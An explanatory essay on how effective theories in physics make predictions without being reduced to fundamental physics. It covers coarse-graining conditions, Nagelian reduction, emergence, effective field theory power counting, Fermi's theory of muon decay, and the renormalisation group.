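# Predicting from higher-level models without reducing them to fundamental physics

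## What an effective theory is and what it would mean to reduce it

An effective theory is meant to hold only within a stated range of scales and to a stated accuracy. Thermodynamics, for example, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas using equations that don't include molecules. Fluid mechanics treats water as a continuous substance with a density and a velocity at every point, and chemists work out most reactions without considering the quarks inside the nuclei. In each case, the same system can also be described in more detail. The more detailed description is called the lower-level or micro theory, and the less detailed one is called the higher-level or macro theory. These labels are relative, since a theory of molecules is higher-level than a theory of electrons and nuclei but lower-level than a theory of how rivers flow.

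The success of such theories is puzzling, because throwing away information about a system usually makes it impossible to predict. Someone who knows where a ball is, but not how fast it is moving, can't predict where it will be next. Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, treat this loss of predictability as the normal case and a working higher-level theory as a special situation. A litre of air at 0 °C and atmospheric pressure holds about 2.7 × 10²² molecules, and a full classical description needs six numbers for each (three for position, three for velocity), or about 1.6 × 10²³ in total. Yet an engineer can use the air's pressure, volume and temperature to predict how it will respond to a piston.

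An effective theory is accurate only within a limited range of conditions, called its domain of validity. In *Effective Theory*, the physicist Lisa Randall uses Newton's laws as an example. They are accurate enough to send a satellite across the Solar System or build a bridge, but they fail at very high speeds and for very small objects. Because physicists know these limits, they can rely on the laws within them without waiting for a final theory.

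### When a coarse description has a law of its own

Coarse-graining is a rule that maps many detailed lower-level states to one less detailed higher-level state. If you toss a hundred coins and record only the number of heads, about 10²⁹ arrangements give the record "fifty heads", according to Chakraborty's *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026). Carroll and Parola require that the rule stay the same over time. Otherwise anyone could regroup the states afterwards to fit whatever had happened, and every system would have a higher-level law.

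Their test for a real higher-level law compares two routes to the same forecast. Let s be a detailed state (a microstate), let f carry each microstate to the one that follows it a moment later, and let C be the coarse-graining, so that C(s) is the group to which s belongs. The groups have a law of their own, F, if

C(f(s)) = F(C(s))

for every microstate s in the domain of validity. On the left, the system evolves in full detail and the coarse-graining comes afterwards. On the right, the coarse-graining comes first and the group evolves by its own law. Two operations commute when their order makes no difference, which is why this is the commuting condition.

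An example with four microstates can show the condition both holding and failing. Suppose state 1 goes to state 3, state 2 goes to state 4, and states 3 and 4 both go to state 1.

| Microstate now | Microstate next | Grouping {1,2}, {3,4} | Grouping {1,3}, {2,4} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | {1,2} → {3,4} | {1,3} → {1,3} |
| 2 | 4 | {1,2} → {3,4} | {2,4} → {2,4} |
| 3 | 1 | {3,4} → {1,2} | {1,3} → {1,3} |
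| 4 | 1 | {3,4} → {1,2} | {2,4} → {1,3} |

Someone who sees only whether the system is in {1,2} or {3,4} can predict which group it will be in at every later step, because it switches groups each time. With the groups {1,3} and {2,4}, an observer who finds the system in {2,4} cannot predict the next group, because state 2 leads to a state inside {2,4} and state 4 leads to one outside it. Both groupings discard one bit out of two, so the amount of information lost does not determine whether a grouping allows prediction. Of the seven ways to divide the four states into two groups, only two allow it. The second separates {2} from {1,3,4}, and its law is trivial because the system is in the larger group from the next step on.

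A grouping that obeys no law over the full set of states can obey one over a narrower domain. No state leads to state 2, so the system can occupy it only at the start. If we exclude that state, a system in {2,4} must be in 4 and will go next to 1, so the grouping obeys a law. Physicists restrict domains for the same reason. Carroll and Parola's example is classical mechanics, which emerges from quantum mechanics when each particle's wave function is nearly independent of the others and stays narrow compared with the distance over which the forces vary.

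Where the lower-level rule gives only probabilities, the corresponding condition, from a theorem by the mathematicians John Kemeny and Laurie Snell, is that every microstate in a group must have the same total probability of moving to any given group. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) illustrates this with a weather model that merges "Rain" and "Snow" into "Bad". A forecaster can ignore which of the two fell today only if fair weather is equally likely after either. In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) call groupings that pass such tests "the exception and not the rule".

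Rosas and colleagues use a slightly looser condition, closure. A higher-level description is closed when its own variables, including their past values, predict its future as well as the lower-level variables would. Suppose a system cycles through four states, a to b to c to d and back to a, and an observer sees only the groups {a,b} and {c,d}. The present group alone does not determine the next one, but the last two groups together do, so the description is closed even though it fails the commuting condition. Carroll and Parola suggest handling such cases by counting past values as part of the present state. Here that does not reduce the number of states, because there are four possible pairs of successive groups, as many as there are microstates.

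Passing the test does not make a description useful, either. Liu and Zhang (2026) point out in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* that lumping every microstate into a single group satisfies any such consistency requirement. The resulting law is perfectly reliable but predicts nothing. A useful higher-level theory must therefore keep some distinctions that people care about and have a law that connects them.

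### Averages over many molecules

Outside toy systems the condition usually holds only approximately, and for a gas, part of the error depends on the number of molecules. Suppose each of N molecules is equally likely to be in the left or the right half of a box, independently of the others. The average number on the left is N/2 and the standard deviation is √N/2, so the typical fluctuation relative to the average is 1/√N, as the Stanford lecture notes *Mathematical Interlude* show. With a hundred molecules that is ten per cent. For the litre of air it is about six parts in a trillion. The number on the left typically fluctuates by about 80 billion molecules, which is too small a change for an ordinary pressure gauge to register.

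Temperature is proportional to the average kinetic energy of the molecules, and *What is emergence, after all?* (Rizi, 2025) gives it the same relative spread of 1/√N. It is therefore sharply defined for a roomful of gas but poorly defined for a handful of molecules. The calculation assumes that the molecules are independent, which fails near some phase transitions, where distant parts of a material fluctuate together. Small fluctuations explain why an average has a definite value at one moment, but they do not show that the averages now determine the averages a second later, which the commuting condition requires.

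### Local levels

In most examples from physics, the two levels are also related in a way that Carroll and Parola call local. Each part of the higher-level system consists of particular lower-level parts, and each lower-level part contributes to only one higher-level part. For example, the Earth is one part of a model of the Solar System. An astronomer can replace the data on all its particles with the position and momentum of their centre of mass and still predict its orbit almost as accurately. Most other ways of discarding the same amount of data would make the prediction useless.

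A fluid is also local, although a continuous substance is very different from a swarm of particles. The density and pressure at a point are averages over the molecules in a small volume around it. Molecules drift between volumes, but the fluid is still local because each volume has its own definite set of molecules at every moment. Carroll and Parola count two parts of a system as near when they interact strongly, even if they are far apart in space, so two people who write to each other online every day are neighbours in a model of opinion.

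Some higher-level things are not local even in this broad sense. For example, a treaty matters in a theory of international relations, but no particular collection of atoms or people is the treaty. The higher-level facts may still depend entirely on the lower-level ones, but a forecaster cannot build up the higher level piece by piece from separate clusters of lower-level parts.

### Reduction

To reduce a higher-level law is to derive it from a lower-level theory, and a physicist can use the law without knowing how to do this. The standard account of reduction comes from the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who argued in 1949 and again in 1961 that all reductions in science have the form of a logical deduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* sets out his two conditions. Derivability requires that the laws of the higher-level theory follow from those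 of the lower-level theory together with auxiliary assumptions. Connectability requires that any terms found only in the higher-level theory be linked to the lower-level theory's vocabulary by further statements, called bridge laws. The usual example of a bridge law is "The temperature of a gas is proportional to the average kinetic energy of its molecules."

The four-state system is a small example of reduction. Its bridge laws are the definitions of the groups: the system is in the first group when it is in state 1 or 2, and in the second when it is in state 3 or 4. Together with the four transitions, these definitions imply the swap. But sixteen different sets of transitions among the four states produce the same swap, so someone who observes only the groups can know their law completely without knowing which transitions the states follow.

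Real cases are rarely this neat. Nagel's own model case was Galileo's law that bodies near the ground fall with constant acceleration, which was supposed to follow from Newton's theory of gravity. Strictly, the law contradicts that theory, in which acceleration depends on distance from the centre of the Earth. Gravity at the top of a hundred-metre tower is weaker than at the bottom by about three parts in a hundred thousand. Nagel later replied that approximations could count among the auxiliary assumptions. In 1967 Kenneth Schaffner proposed instead that physicists deduce a corrected version of the old theory, close enough to the original to explain why the original worked as well as it did.

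Schaffner's last requirement is important for effective theories. John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim had earlier required only that the lower-level theory account for all the observations that the higher-level one explained, and do so more economically. Replacing phlogiston with oxygen in the theory of combustion meets that standard, and nobody used phlogiston afterwards. General relativity, by contrast, shows why Newton's equations give good answers when speeds are low and gravity is weak, which justifies continuing to use them under those conditions.

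### Supervenience and emergence

Supervenience is a weaker relation than reduction. The higher level supervenes on the lower when nothing can change at the higher level unless something changes at the lower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's slogan for this is "there cannot be an A-difference without a B-difference". For example, two paintings that match particle for particle must also match in the arrangement of their colours and shapes, even if nobody can define that arrangement in terms of particles. In *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience*, the philosopher Jeremy Butterfield treats supervenience as reduction that allows infinitely long definitions.

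Supervenience alone does not make prediction possible. Any grouping of microstates supervenes on them, because the microstate always fixes the group. In the four-state system, this is as true of the lawless groups {1,3} and {2,4} as it is of the groups that swap. A person can therefore be certain that the small-scale facts determine the large-scale ones and still have no large-scale law.

Emergence means higher-level behaviour that is new relative to the parts. It is weak if the behaviour follows from the lower level in principle, and strong if it does not. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, gives cellular automata, grids of cells that change by simple rules, as a clear case of weak emergence without strong. They produce moving shapes that few people would expect from the rules, but that can be deduced from the rules and the starting pattern. Chalmers defines weak emergence by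 this surprise. Carroll and Parola object that surprise varies with the observer, and instead classify emergence by the relation between the higher-level and lower-level theories.

Strong emergence is an older and more radical idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* traces its most developed early form to the philosopher C. D. Broad. In 1925 he held that the parts of a whole completely determine certain of its features, but that nobody could deduce those features "even in theory" from knowledge of the parts in isolation or in other wholes. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case. He argues that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about the brain still could not deduce what it is like to see red. He thinks the facts of chemistry, biology and economics are deducible from the physical facts together with the facts about consciousness.

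Carroll and Parola argue that strong emergence faces a dilemma. A theory of the parts implies something about how a large collection of them will behave. Either that prediction is wrong, and the theory was mistaken or incomplete from the start, or it is right, and the behaviour was deducible after all. They offer one way out, which is that extra variables might affect the parts only in certain large assemblies, so that experiments on a few particles would never reveal them. This is coherent, but they find no reason in known physics to believe it and many reasons to doubt it. According to Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, strong emergence is also incompatible with physicalism, the view that everything is ultimately physical, while weak emergence is compatible with it.

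### Two claims called reductionism

People who argue about reductionism often defend different claims. Adlam (2024), in *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism*, distinguishes two of them. Methodological reductionism holds that the best way to study a system is to derive its large-scale behaviour from its small-scale behaviour plus suitable assumptions. Ontological reductionism is the claim that everything at large scales supervenes on what happens at smaller ones, whether or not any scientist can write down the derivation.

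The ontological claim can be true even where the advice is bad. A usable derivation needs fairly stable large-scale behaviour to derive, a fairly simple small-scale theory to derive it from, and assumptions about starting conditions and bridge laws that people can formulate. Adlam notes that any of these may be missing even when supervenience is perfect. A hydrologist may believe that a river is nothing over and above its molecules and still have no reason to start a flood forecast from them. Adlam also doubts the ontological claim itself in quantum field theory, the physics of fields and particles at very small distances. This is a minority position, which Adlam presents as a possibility that current theory leaves open.

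Predicting from a higher-level model without reducing it sets aside the methodological advice to reduce it, but doesn't settle the ontological question. The dispute is over what the success of such predictions means. Reductionists hold that lower-level physics explains why effective theories work and where they stop working. Pluralists hold that each level has its own laws, which are legitimate even if they aren't derived from a lower level. On the pattern view, a level is legitimate because it allows good predictions from far less information than the level below it requires.

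## How physicists build a theory for one scale and estimate its error

Reductionists, pluralists and supporters of the pattern view accept the same technical account of how physicists build effective theories. The account depends on a ratio between two scales, which a pair of electric charges can illustrate.

Put two equal charges a distance 2d apart. An observer on the line through them, outside the pair, measures the electric potential at a distance r from their midpoint. In units where a single charge has the potential 1/r, the pair has

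V = 1/(r − d) + 1/(r + d) = (2/r) × [1 + (d/r)² + (d/r)⁴ + …].

The first term is the potential of a single charge of twice the size at the midpoint. For an observer at r = 10d, keeping only this term gives an error of 1.01% of the term, close to the 1% estimated from the first dropped term. At r = 2d, the estimate is 25% and the actual error is 33%. At r = d, the series diverges because the observer has reached one of the charges.

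*Introduction to Effective Field Theories* (Manohar, 2018) covers the general case, in which any cluster of charges has such an expansion. An observer who knows nothing about the cluster can measure the potential from far away, fit the coefficients, and use them as clues to how the charges are arranged. For the pair of charges here, the odd powers of d/r are missing because the pair is symmetric, and how quickly the terms shrink gives the value of d.

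### From fields to a finite list of terms

An effective field theory (EFT) applies the same idea to fields, the quantities spread through space whose ripples we detect as particles. Physicists begin by choosing an energy E and listing the fields that matter at that energy, which can take judgement. At low energies, for example, it is convenient to describe the strong nuclear force using protons, neutrons and pions, although the deeper theory contains only quarks and gluons. One EFT for high-energy collisions has more fields than the theory behind it, so Manohar rejects the common picture of an EFT as the original theory with some variables deleted.

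Physicists next decide which symmetries the theory must respect, such as the conservation of electric charge, and write down every term those symmetries allow. The terms go into the theory's Lagrangian, the formula for calculating how particles move and react. Physicists can't simply leave out an allowed term, because quantum corrections from the other terms will generally produce it again.

The list is infinite, so physicists put it in order. They use units in which the speed of light and Planck's constant equal one, so that energies, masses and inverse lengths all have the same unit. The dimension of a term is the number of powers of energy its fields contribute. Because the Lagrangian itself has dimension four, a term with fields of dimension six needs a coefficient proportional to 1/Λ², where Λ is the cutoff, the energy beyond which the theory makes no claim. The Lagrangian then has the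 form

L = L₄ + L₅/Λ + L₆/Λ² + …

where L₄ contains the terms of dimension four or less. At energy E, a single term of dimension D changes the result by a relative amount of roughly (E/Λ)^(D−4). If E is a tenth of Λ, terms of dimension six matter at the level of 1% and terms of dimension eight at 0.01%. This ordering is called power counting.

A calculation to any chosen accuracy needs only a finite number of terms. Physicists use some measurements to fix the coefficients of those terms and the rest to test the theory. For example, second-order calculations for particles that contain a heavy quark need two additional constants. Two pieces of data determine these constants, which then appear in the predictions for both masses and decay spectra. Manohar contrasts this with an older quark model that describes the properties of such composite particles to within about 25%. That model is not the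 first term of an expansion, so physicists can't improve it by adding the next term.

These steps can explain why the sky is blue. Visible light has a wavelength thousands of times the width of an atom, so the theory can treat the atom as a neutral point. The symmetries of electromagnetism allow the atom to respond only to the electric and magnetic fields, and the lowest-order terms contain the square of one field or the other. Each field contributes a factor of the light's frequency ω. The amplitude, whose square gives the probability, therefore grows as ω², and the amount of scattering as ω⁴. Light of twice the frequency scatters 16 times as strongly, so the sky is blue. The structure of the atom affects only the overall strength, which an experiment can measure. The argument fails when the light has enough energy to excite the atom's electrons.

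A mistake about symmetry can ruin such an estimate. Photons can scatter off each other, though only very weakly, by interacting through short-lived electrons and positrons. At energies far below the electron's mass, the lowest allowed term has dimension eight, and the exact answer is about 1.5 times the power-counting estimate. Someone who forgot gauge symmetry, which rules out terms that depend directly on the electromagnetic potentials, would start with a term of dimension four. For photons of one electronvolt, their estimate would be too large by a factor of about 5 × 10⁴⁵.

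### Estimating the error

The usual error estimate is the size of the first term left out. *Uncertainties with low-resolution nuclear forces* (2025) writes it as c × (Q/Λ)^(k+1) for a calculation that keeps terms up to order k, where Q is the typical momentum in the process. Nobody has calculated that term, so c is unknown, and physicists assume c has a "natural" size, neither very large nor very small compared with one. This assumption can fail, and the best-known reason for doubting it is the unexpectedly small mass of the Higgs boson.

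*Scattering Observables from Few-Body Densities and Application in Light Nuclei* (2026) therefore treats the simple estimate as a lower bound on the uncertainty. It also checks whether predictions change with a second kind of cutoff, an artificial momentum limit that physicists often insert to keep intermediate steps of a calculation finite. This limit has no physical meaning, so if changing it shifts a prediction, the size of the shift gives separate evidence about what the calculation is missing.

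The physical cutoff can also be uncertain. *Inferring the breakdown scales of the chiral expansions for g_A and m_N* (2025) estimated it from how quickly successive terms shrink in the low-energy theory of protons, neutrons and pions. The estimate was about 230 MeV (million electronvolts) for the strength with which a proton or neutron takes part in beta decay, and 490 MeV for the mass of the proton or neutron. Earlier work on collisions between two such particles had found about 600 MeV. The pion's mass is about 140 MeV, so the expansion parameter, which is that mass divided by the cutoff, is roughly 0.6 for the beta-decay strength and 0.3 for the proton or neutron mass. The theory's precision and domain of validity therefore depend on the quantity being predicted as well as on the energy.

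Errors also enter through the fitted coefficients. In the example of the two charges, suppose an observer assumes there is only one charge and measures its size at r = 10d. The fit gives 2.02 instead of 2, an error of 1%, because the fitted charge includes the effect of the missing term. The observer then uses this charge to predict the potential at r = 11d. Dropping the second term would by itself cause an error of 0.8% there, but the fitted charge compensates for most of it, and the prediction is off by less than 0.2%. Carter, Furnstahl and colleagues found the same effect in real EFTs (*Neglecting correlations leads to misestimated model errors in EFT predictions*, 2026). When the predicted quantity is closely related to the data used for fitting, the total uncertainty can be smaller than either source of error alone, so adding the two as if they were independent gives the wrong answer.

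### Top-down and bottom-up

When physicists already know the deeper theory, they build an EFT from it, or top-down, because the EFT is easier to use. They calculate its coefficients by requiring that both theories give the same low-energy results, a step called matching. When they don't know the deeper theory, they build the EFT bottom-up and take the coefficients from experiment. Sometimes they must rely on experiment even when they know the deeper theory. For example, deriving the low-energy theory of pions from the known theory of quarks and gluons is so hard that physicists usually fit the pion theory's coefficients to data.

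The largest current bottom-up project extends the Standard Model, the established theory of all known particles and forces except gravity. Physicists add higher-dimension terms to represent the effects of undiscovered heavy particles. Dimension six alone allows 2,499 independent terms, excluding those that would let protons decay. *Fingerprinting New Physics with Effective Field Theories* (2025) explains that this approach is attractive because experimenters can determine the terms' coefficients once, and theorists can then compare them with many candidate theories.

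Physicists can use power counting to estimate the size of an effect before anyone measures its coefficient. Suppose unknown physics at 10¹⁵ GeV allows protons to decay (a GeV is a billion electronvolts, roughly the mass of a proton). If the lowest-dimension term responsible has dimension six, Manohar estimates that the proton's lifetime is about 10³⁰ years. If it has dimension five, the lifetime is about one year, which experiments rule out.

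### Fermi's theory and the lifetime of the muon

A theory that starts as bottom-up can later count as top-down. *A glimpse of heavy scales through the electroweak resonance theory* (2018) gives the example of Enrico Fermi's theory of the weak nuclear force, which was bottom-up when physicists had no deeper theory.

Fermi developed his theory of the weak interaction in 1933 to explain beta decay, in which a neutron turns into a proton, an electron and an antineutrino. He had little to work with, according to Hartmann (2001) in *Effective Field Theories, Reductionism and Scientific Explanation*. He assumed that the four particles interact at a single point, and he took the strength of the interaction from experiment. When physicists discovered in the 1950s that the weak force distinguishes left from right, they had to revise the theory. Relativity allows only five basic kinds of point interaction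 between four such particles, and physicists used experiments to select one combination of them, which is still in use.

The same interaction makes the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, decay into an electron, a neutrino and an antineutrino. In the Standard Model this happens in two steps. The muon turns into a neutrino by emitting a W boson, and the W then produces the other two particles. If g is the strength with which the W couples to them, M_W its mass and q the energy and momentum it carries, its exchange contributes

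g²/[8(M_W² − q²)] = (g²/8M_W²) × (1 + q²/M_W² + …).

The muon's mass, m, is about 0.106 GeV and the W's is about 80 GeV, so q²/M_W² is never more than about two millionths. The first term does not depend on q at all, so it describes an interaction at a single point. Matching it to Fermi's theory gives his constant, G_F:

G_F/√2 = g²/(8M_W²).

The theory then predicts a decay rate of

Γ = G_F²m⁵/(192π³).

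Dimensional analysis explains most of this formula. A rate has the unit of energy, and G_F² has the unit 1/energy⁴. If one neglects the electron's mass, the muon's mass is the only other scale, so it must appear to the fifth power. The factor 192π³ comes from adding up all the ways the three outgoing particles can share the energy. With G_F = 1.166 × 10⁻⁵ GeV⁻², the rate corresponds to an average lifetime of about 2.19 microseconds, compared with a measured value of 2.197 microseconds.

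Leaving out the W boson causes almost none of the gap. According to *W-propagator corrections to muon and tau leptonic decays* (Fael, Mercolli and Passera, 2013), electromagnetic effects reduce the decay rate by 0.42%. The electron's mass reduces it by another 0.02%, and together the two corrections bring the predicted muon lifetime to 2.197 microseconds. Both come from Fermi's theory combined with ordinary electromagnetism.

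Ferroglia, Greub and colleagues (2013), in *Contributions of the W-boson propagator to muon and tau leptonic decay rates*, calculated the W's correction to the muon's decay rate. The leading term increases the rate by a fraction (3/5)(m/M_W)², or 1.04 parts in a million. The factor 3/5 arises because squaring the amplitude doubles the correction q²/M_W², and q² averages three tenths of the muon's mass squared. The correction shortens the muon's lifetime by about 2.3 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). Carey, Gorringe and Hertzog (2021), in *Mulan*, review the most precise measurement of that lifetime, which used 1.6 × 10¹² muon decays. Its uncertainty was 2.2 picoseconds, so even this experiment could barely detect the effect of the W, the particle that causes the decay.

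### Testing the constant elsewhere

Physicists now obtain G_F from the muon's lifetime, so the theory's agreement with that lifetime doesn't test the theory. They define the constant using Fermi's theory, without the W correction. Ferroglia and colleagues count this as an advantage, because nobody has to redefine the constant when someone discovers a new particle that contributes to muon decay. To test the theory, physicists use the same constant to predict something else, such as how the electron's energy varies from one muon decay to another. The theory has no further constants to adjust for that prediction.

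The tau, a still heavier relative of the electron, provides another test. *Precision Muon Physics* (2015) describes comparing tau and muon decays as a natural way to check that the weak force acts equally on all three particles. The tau is 16.8 times as heavy as the muon, so the m⁵ in the formula makes its decay into an electron 1.35 million times as fast. The tau decays this way 17.8% of the time, so its total lifetime should be about 0.29 picoseconds, which matches experiments.

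More demanding tests use g and M_W. The Standard Model relates g to other measured quantities, including the electric charge and the mass of the Z boson, the W's neutral partner. Physicists combine these quantities with G_F to predict the W's mass. *The Higgs boson through the lens of electroweak precision data* (Fischer, Haller and colleagues, 2026) gives a prediction of 80.3558 ± 0.0061 GeV. The measured average is 80.3625 ± 0.0077 GeV, which agrees to within one part in ten thousand. This average leaves out a result from the CDF experiment in the United States, 80.432 ± 0.016 GeV after adjustment, which differs from the other measurements by almost four standard deviations for reasons nobody has explained.

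Physicists can also infer G_F without using muons. Crivellin, Hoferichter and Manzari (2021), in *The Fermi constant from muon decay versus electroweak fits and CKM unitarity*, did this in two ways. Data on the W and Z bosons gave a value 0.07% above the one from muon decay, a difference of two standard deviations. Nuclear beta decay, combined with the Standard Model's rule for how quarks mix, gave a value 0.07% below it, a difference of three standard deviations. The newer fit by Fischer and colleagues uses a lower W mass and finds good overall consistency. The disagreement involving the W and Z has therefore probably shrunk, but the new fit does not affect the disagreement involving beta decay.

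### Where Fermi's theory breaks down

Physicists could use Fermi's theory to estimate the energy at which it fails, without knowing what would replace it. The theory's expansion parameter is G_F times the square of the energy, which is about 10⁻⁷ for a decaying muon and reaches one at 293 GeV. According to Hartmann, the theory violates unitarity (the requirement that the probabilities of all outcomes add up to one) at about 300 GeV.

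That limit was an upper bound, and the W turned out to be much lighter. Low-energy data could not have determined its mass, because G_F depends only on the ratio g/M_W. With g = 0.65, the mass must be 80 GeV, but if g had equaled the electric charge, about 0.30 in the same units, the mass would have been 37 GeV. The correction q²/M_W² depends only on the mass, but it was far too small to measure. The formula also shows that the weak force is weak at low energies because the W is so heavy, even though g is larger than the electric charge.

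Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, found the W boson in 1983, fifty years after Fermi's first paper. For most of that time, the theory had correctly described weak decays even though it contained nothing about how the weak force works at short distances.

### Why such theories became respectable

Even so, many physicists regarded Fermi's theory as provisional. Calculations in quantum field theory add up contributions from every momentum that short-lived intermediate particles could have, and the sums are often infinite. By the late 1940s physicists had learned to absorb the infinities of quantum electrodynamics, the theory of electrons and light, into the values of the electron's mass and charge. A theory is renormalisable if a finite number of constants can absorb all its infinities. Fermi's theory needs new constants at each higher order of the calculation, so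 it is not renormalisable. According to Hartmann, non-renormalisable theories had "at best a provisional status" until the 1970s.

Power counting removes most of the objection, because an EFT needs only a finite number of constants at any finite accuracy. A theory meant to be exact at every energy would fail if it needed infinitely many. Hartmann traces physicists' change of mind to the renormalisation group (RG), which Leo Kadanoff, Michael Fisher and above all Kenneth Wilson developed while studying materials. Rivat (2020), in *Representation and Realism in the Age of Effective Theories*, distinguishes Wilson's approach, which treats the cutoff as a physical limit, from an older one that tries to remove the cutoff at the end of the calculation.

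In 1975 Thomas Appelquist and James Carazzone proved the decoupling theorem, which applies to renormalisable theories that contain both light and heavy particles. Under certain conditions, the heavy particles affect low-energy physics only by changing the values of the light particles' constants, apart from effects that shrink as the heavy masses grow. In 1979 Steven Weinberg published what Hartmann counts as the first paper on effective field theories (EFTs). Physicists have since applied the approach to the Standard Model itself. Castellani (2000) reports in *Reductionism, Emergence, and Effective Field Theories* that they came to regard the model as the low-energy limit of some deeper theory, which may not even be a field theory.

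Decoupling depends on which quantities one holds fixed. Manohar considers changing the mass of the top quark, the heaviest known particle, while keeping the strong force at its present strength at very high energies. The proton's mass would then be proportional to the top quark's mass raised to the power 2/27. A top quark 10% heavier would make protons 0.7% heavier, which would make steel heavier too. Bridge builders can ignore this because they use the measured density of steel, which already includes the top quark's effect.

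### The renormalisation group, step by step

A theory's constants can have different values at different scales. For example, the strength of the strong force is about 0.12 at the mass of the Z boson and 0.22 at the mass of the bottom quark, which is about a twentieth of the Z boson's mass. Physicists calculate such changes with the renormalization group (RG). Its simplest example is a row of tiny magnets called the one-dimensional Ising chain.

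Each magnet, or spin, points either up (+1) or down (−1) and interacts only with its two neighbours. Each pair of neighbours contributes a factor of e^K if they agree and e^(−K) if they disagree, and the probability of an arrangement is proportional to the product of these factors. The constant K is the strength of the interaction divided by the temperature, so a large K means the spins have a strong tendency to line up.

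Now remove every second spin, and ask how the remaining ones influence one another. Take a spin that is about to go. If its two neighbours agree, it can either match both or oppose both, so its two possible states contribute e²ᴷ + e⁻²ᴷ. If its neighbours disagree, it always matches one and opposes the other, so each state contributes 1 and the total is 2. After the removal, these neighbours are next to each other. For them to behave exactly as before, they need a direct interaction K′ that makes agreement more likely than disagreement by the same factor:

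e²ᴷ′ = (e²ᴷ + e⁻²ᴷ)/2.

This is equivalent to

tanh K′ = (tanh K)²,

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as K grows. The new chain has half as many spins and obeys a law of the same form, with a different constant. Starting from K = 1, the right-hand side of the first equation is 3.76, so K′ is 0.66. Repeating the step gives the following values.

| Spacing of the remaining spins | K | tanh K |
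|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 16 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| 32 | 0.00016 | 0.00016 |

The last column also gives the correlation between spins at that spacing in the original chain, where 1 means they always agree and 0 means they are unrelated. The surviving spins are unchanged, so the shorter chain predicts their statistics exactly. At a spacing of 32 they are practically independent, so a theory of those spins alone would work well without any interactions.

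### Fixed points and universality

A fixed point is a value of K that the step leaves unchanged. The chain has two fixed points. At K = 0 the spins don't affect each other, and at infinite K, which corresponds to absolute zero, they all point the same way. Any finite K, however large, shrinks towards zero as the step is repeated. A long chain is therefore disordered, and not a magnet, at any temperature above absolute zero.

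In two or three dimensions, another fixed point lies in between and corresponds to the critical temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetism. The calculation is harder in these dimensions because removing spins creates new interactions between more distant spins and among groups of four or more. Physicists have to track many constants at once and usually need approximations.

Near a fixed point, doubling the scale multiplies a small deviation in each suitable combination of constants by 2^y. Physicists call deviations with positive y relevant, because they grow, and those with negative y irrelevant, because they shrink. With y = −2, a deviation falls to a quarter of its size at each doubling and to about a millionth after ten doublings.

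Power counting is a special case of this. To a first approximation, a term of dimension D in a Lagrangian has y = 4 − D, so a dimension-six term has y = −2. The W's correction to muon decay shrinks at the same rate relative to Fermi's term, by a factor of four each time the energy halves. Halving the W's mass just under ten times gives the muon's mass, so the correction is about two parts in a million before multiplying by the factor of 3/5. Fermi's interaction is itself "irrelevant" in the technical sense, but muons would not decay without it.

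The same reasoning explains universality, in which systems with different small-scale make-up show the same large-scale behaviour. As a magnet warms towards its critical temperature T_c, its magnetisation falls to zero in proportion to (T_c − T)^β. The difference in density between a liquid and its vapour falls to zero in the same way as they warm towards their critical point. The exponent β is close to 0.326 for fluids and for three-dimensional magnets whose spins favour a single axis. The chemist Edward Guggenheim had already plotted the densities of eight simple substances, including neon, oxygen and methane, in 1945 and found that they fell on nearly the same curve, with an exponent of about a third.

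An older method, mean-field theory, gives an exponent of 0.5. It replaces the neighbours of each spin with their average and so ignores fluctuations, which extend over all distances near a critical point. The difference between the exponents is easy to detect. If an experimenter moves from 1% below the critical temperature to 0.01% below it, mean-field theory predicts that the magnetisation will fall by a factor of 10, while an exponent of 0.326 gives a factor of 4.5.

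In RG terms, the fluid and the magnet approach the same fixed point, which has only two relevant directions. In a magnet they correspond to the temperature and the applied magnetic field, and in a fluid to combinations of temperature and pressure. Experimenters must adjust both to reach the critical point. The shapes of the molecules and the layout of the crystal affect only irrelevant directions, whose effects shrink at larger scales.

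The details still determine where the critical point is. It lies at 374 °C for water and about 17 °C for xenon, and the exponent doesn't help predict either temperature. The exponent depends on the number of dimensions and the symmetry of the spins. It is exactly 1/8 for the two-dimensional Ising model and about 0.37 for three-dimensional magnets whose spins can point in any direction. Further from the critical point, irrelevant terms shrink less, and differences between substances reappear.

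## The reductionist case that lower-level physics explains why effective theories work

Reductionists can still want to keep the higher-level sciences. Steven Weinberg, whose 1979 paper helped to found effective field theory, was also a prominent defender of reductionism, which he held as a claim about why the laws of these sciences are true. He expected thermodynamics and fluid mechanics to last. In *Newtonianism, reductionism and the art of congressional testimony*, Weinberg (1987) pointed out that a computer able to follow every molecule in a glass of water would produce only "a mountain of computer tape", in which nobody could recognise turbulence or temperature. He also thought that biologists and solid-state physicists probably already had all the particle physics they needed.

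### Explanations that point downward

Weinberg had a practical reason to make the claim. In 1987 the US Congress was deciding whether to spend 4.4 billion dollars on a particle accelerator 53 miles around, and the physicists Philip Anderson and James Krumhansl opposed it. Weinberg thought particle physics was more fundamental than the physics of solids and liquids, though he agreed with them that it was no more profound and less sure to produce immediate technology. Scientists explain why a general law is true partly by using other general laws. For example, Newton's laws explain Kepler's laws of planetary motion, even though Newton worked backwards from Kepler's laws to the law of gravity. Weinberg claimed that if you follow such explanations back from any science, they converge on the physics of the very small.

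This could have turned out differently. In the 1920s and 1930s, Niels Bohr and Erwin Schrödinger both believed that physics as then understood could not account for life. Later work on how enzymes speed up reactions explained the orderliness that had puzzled Schrödinger.

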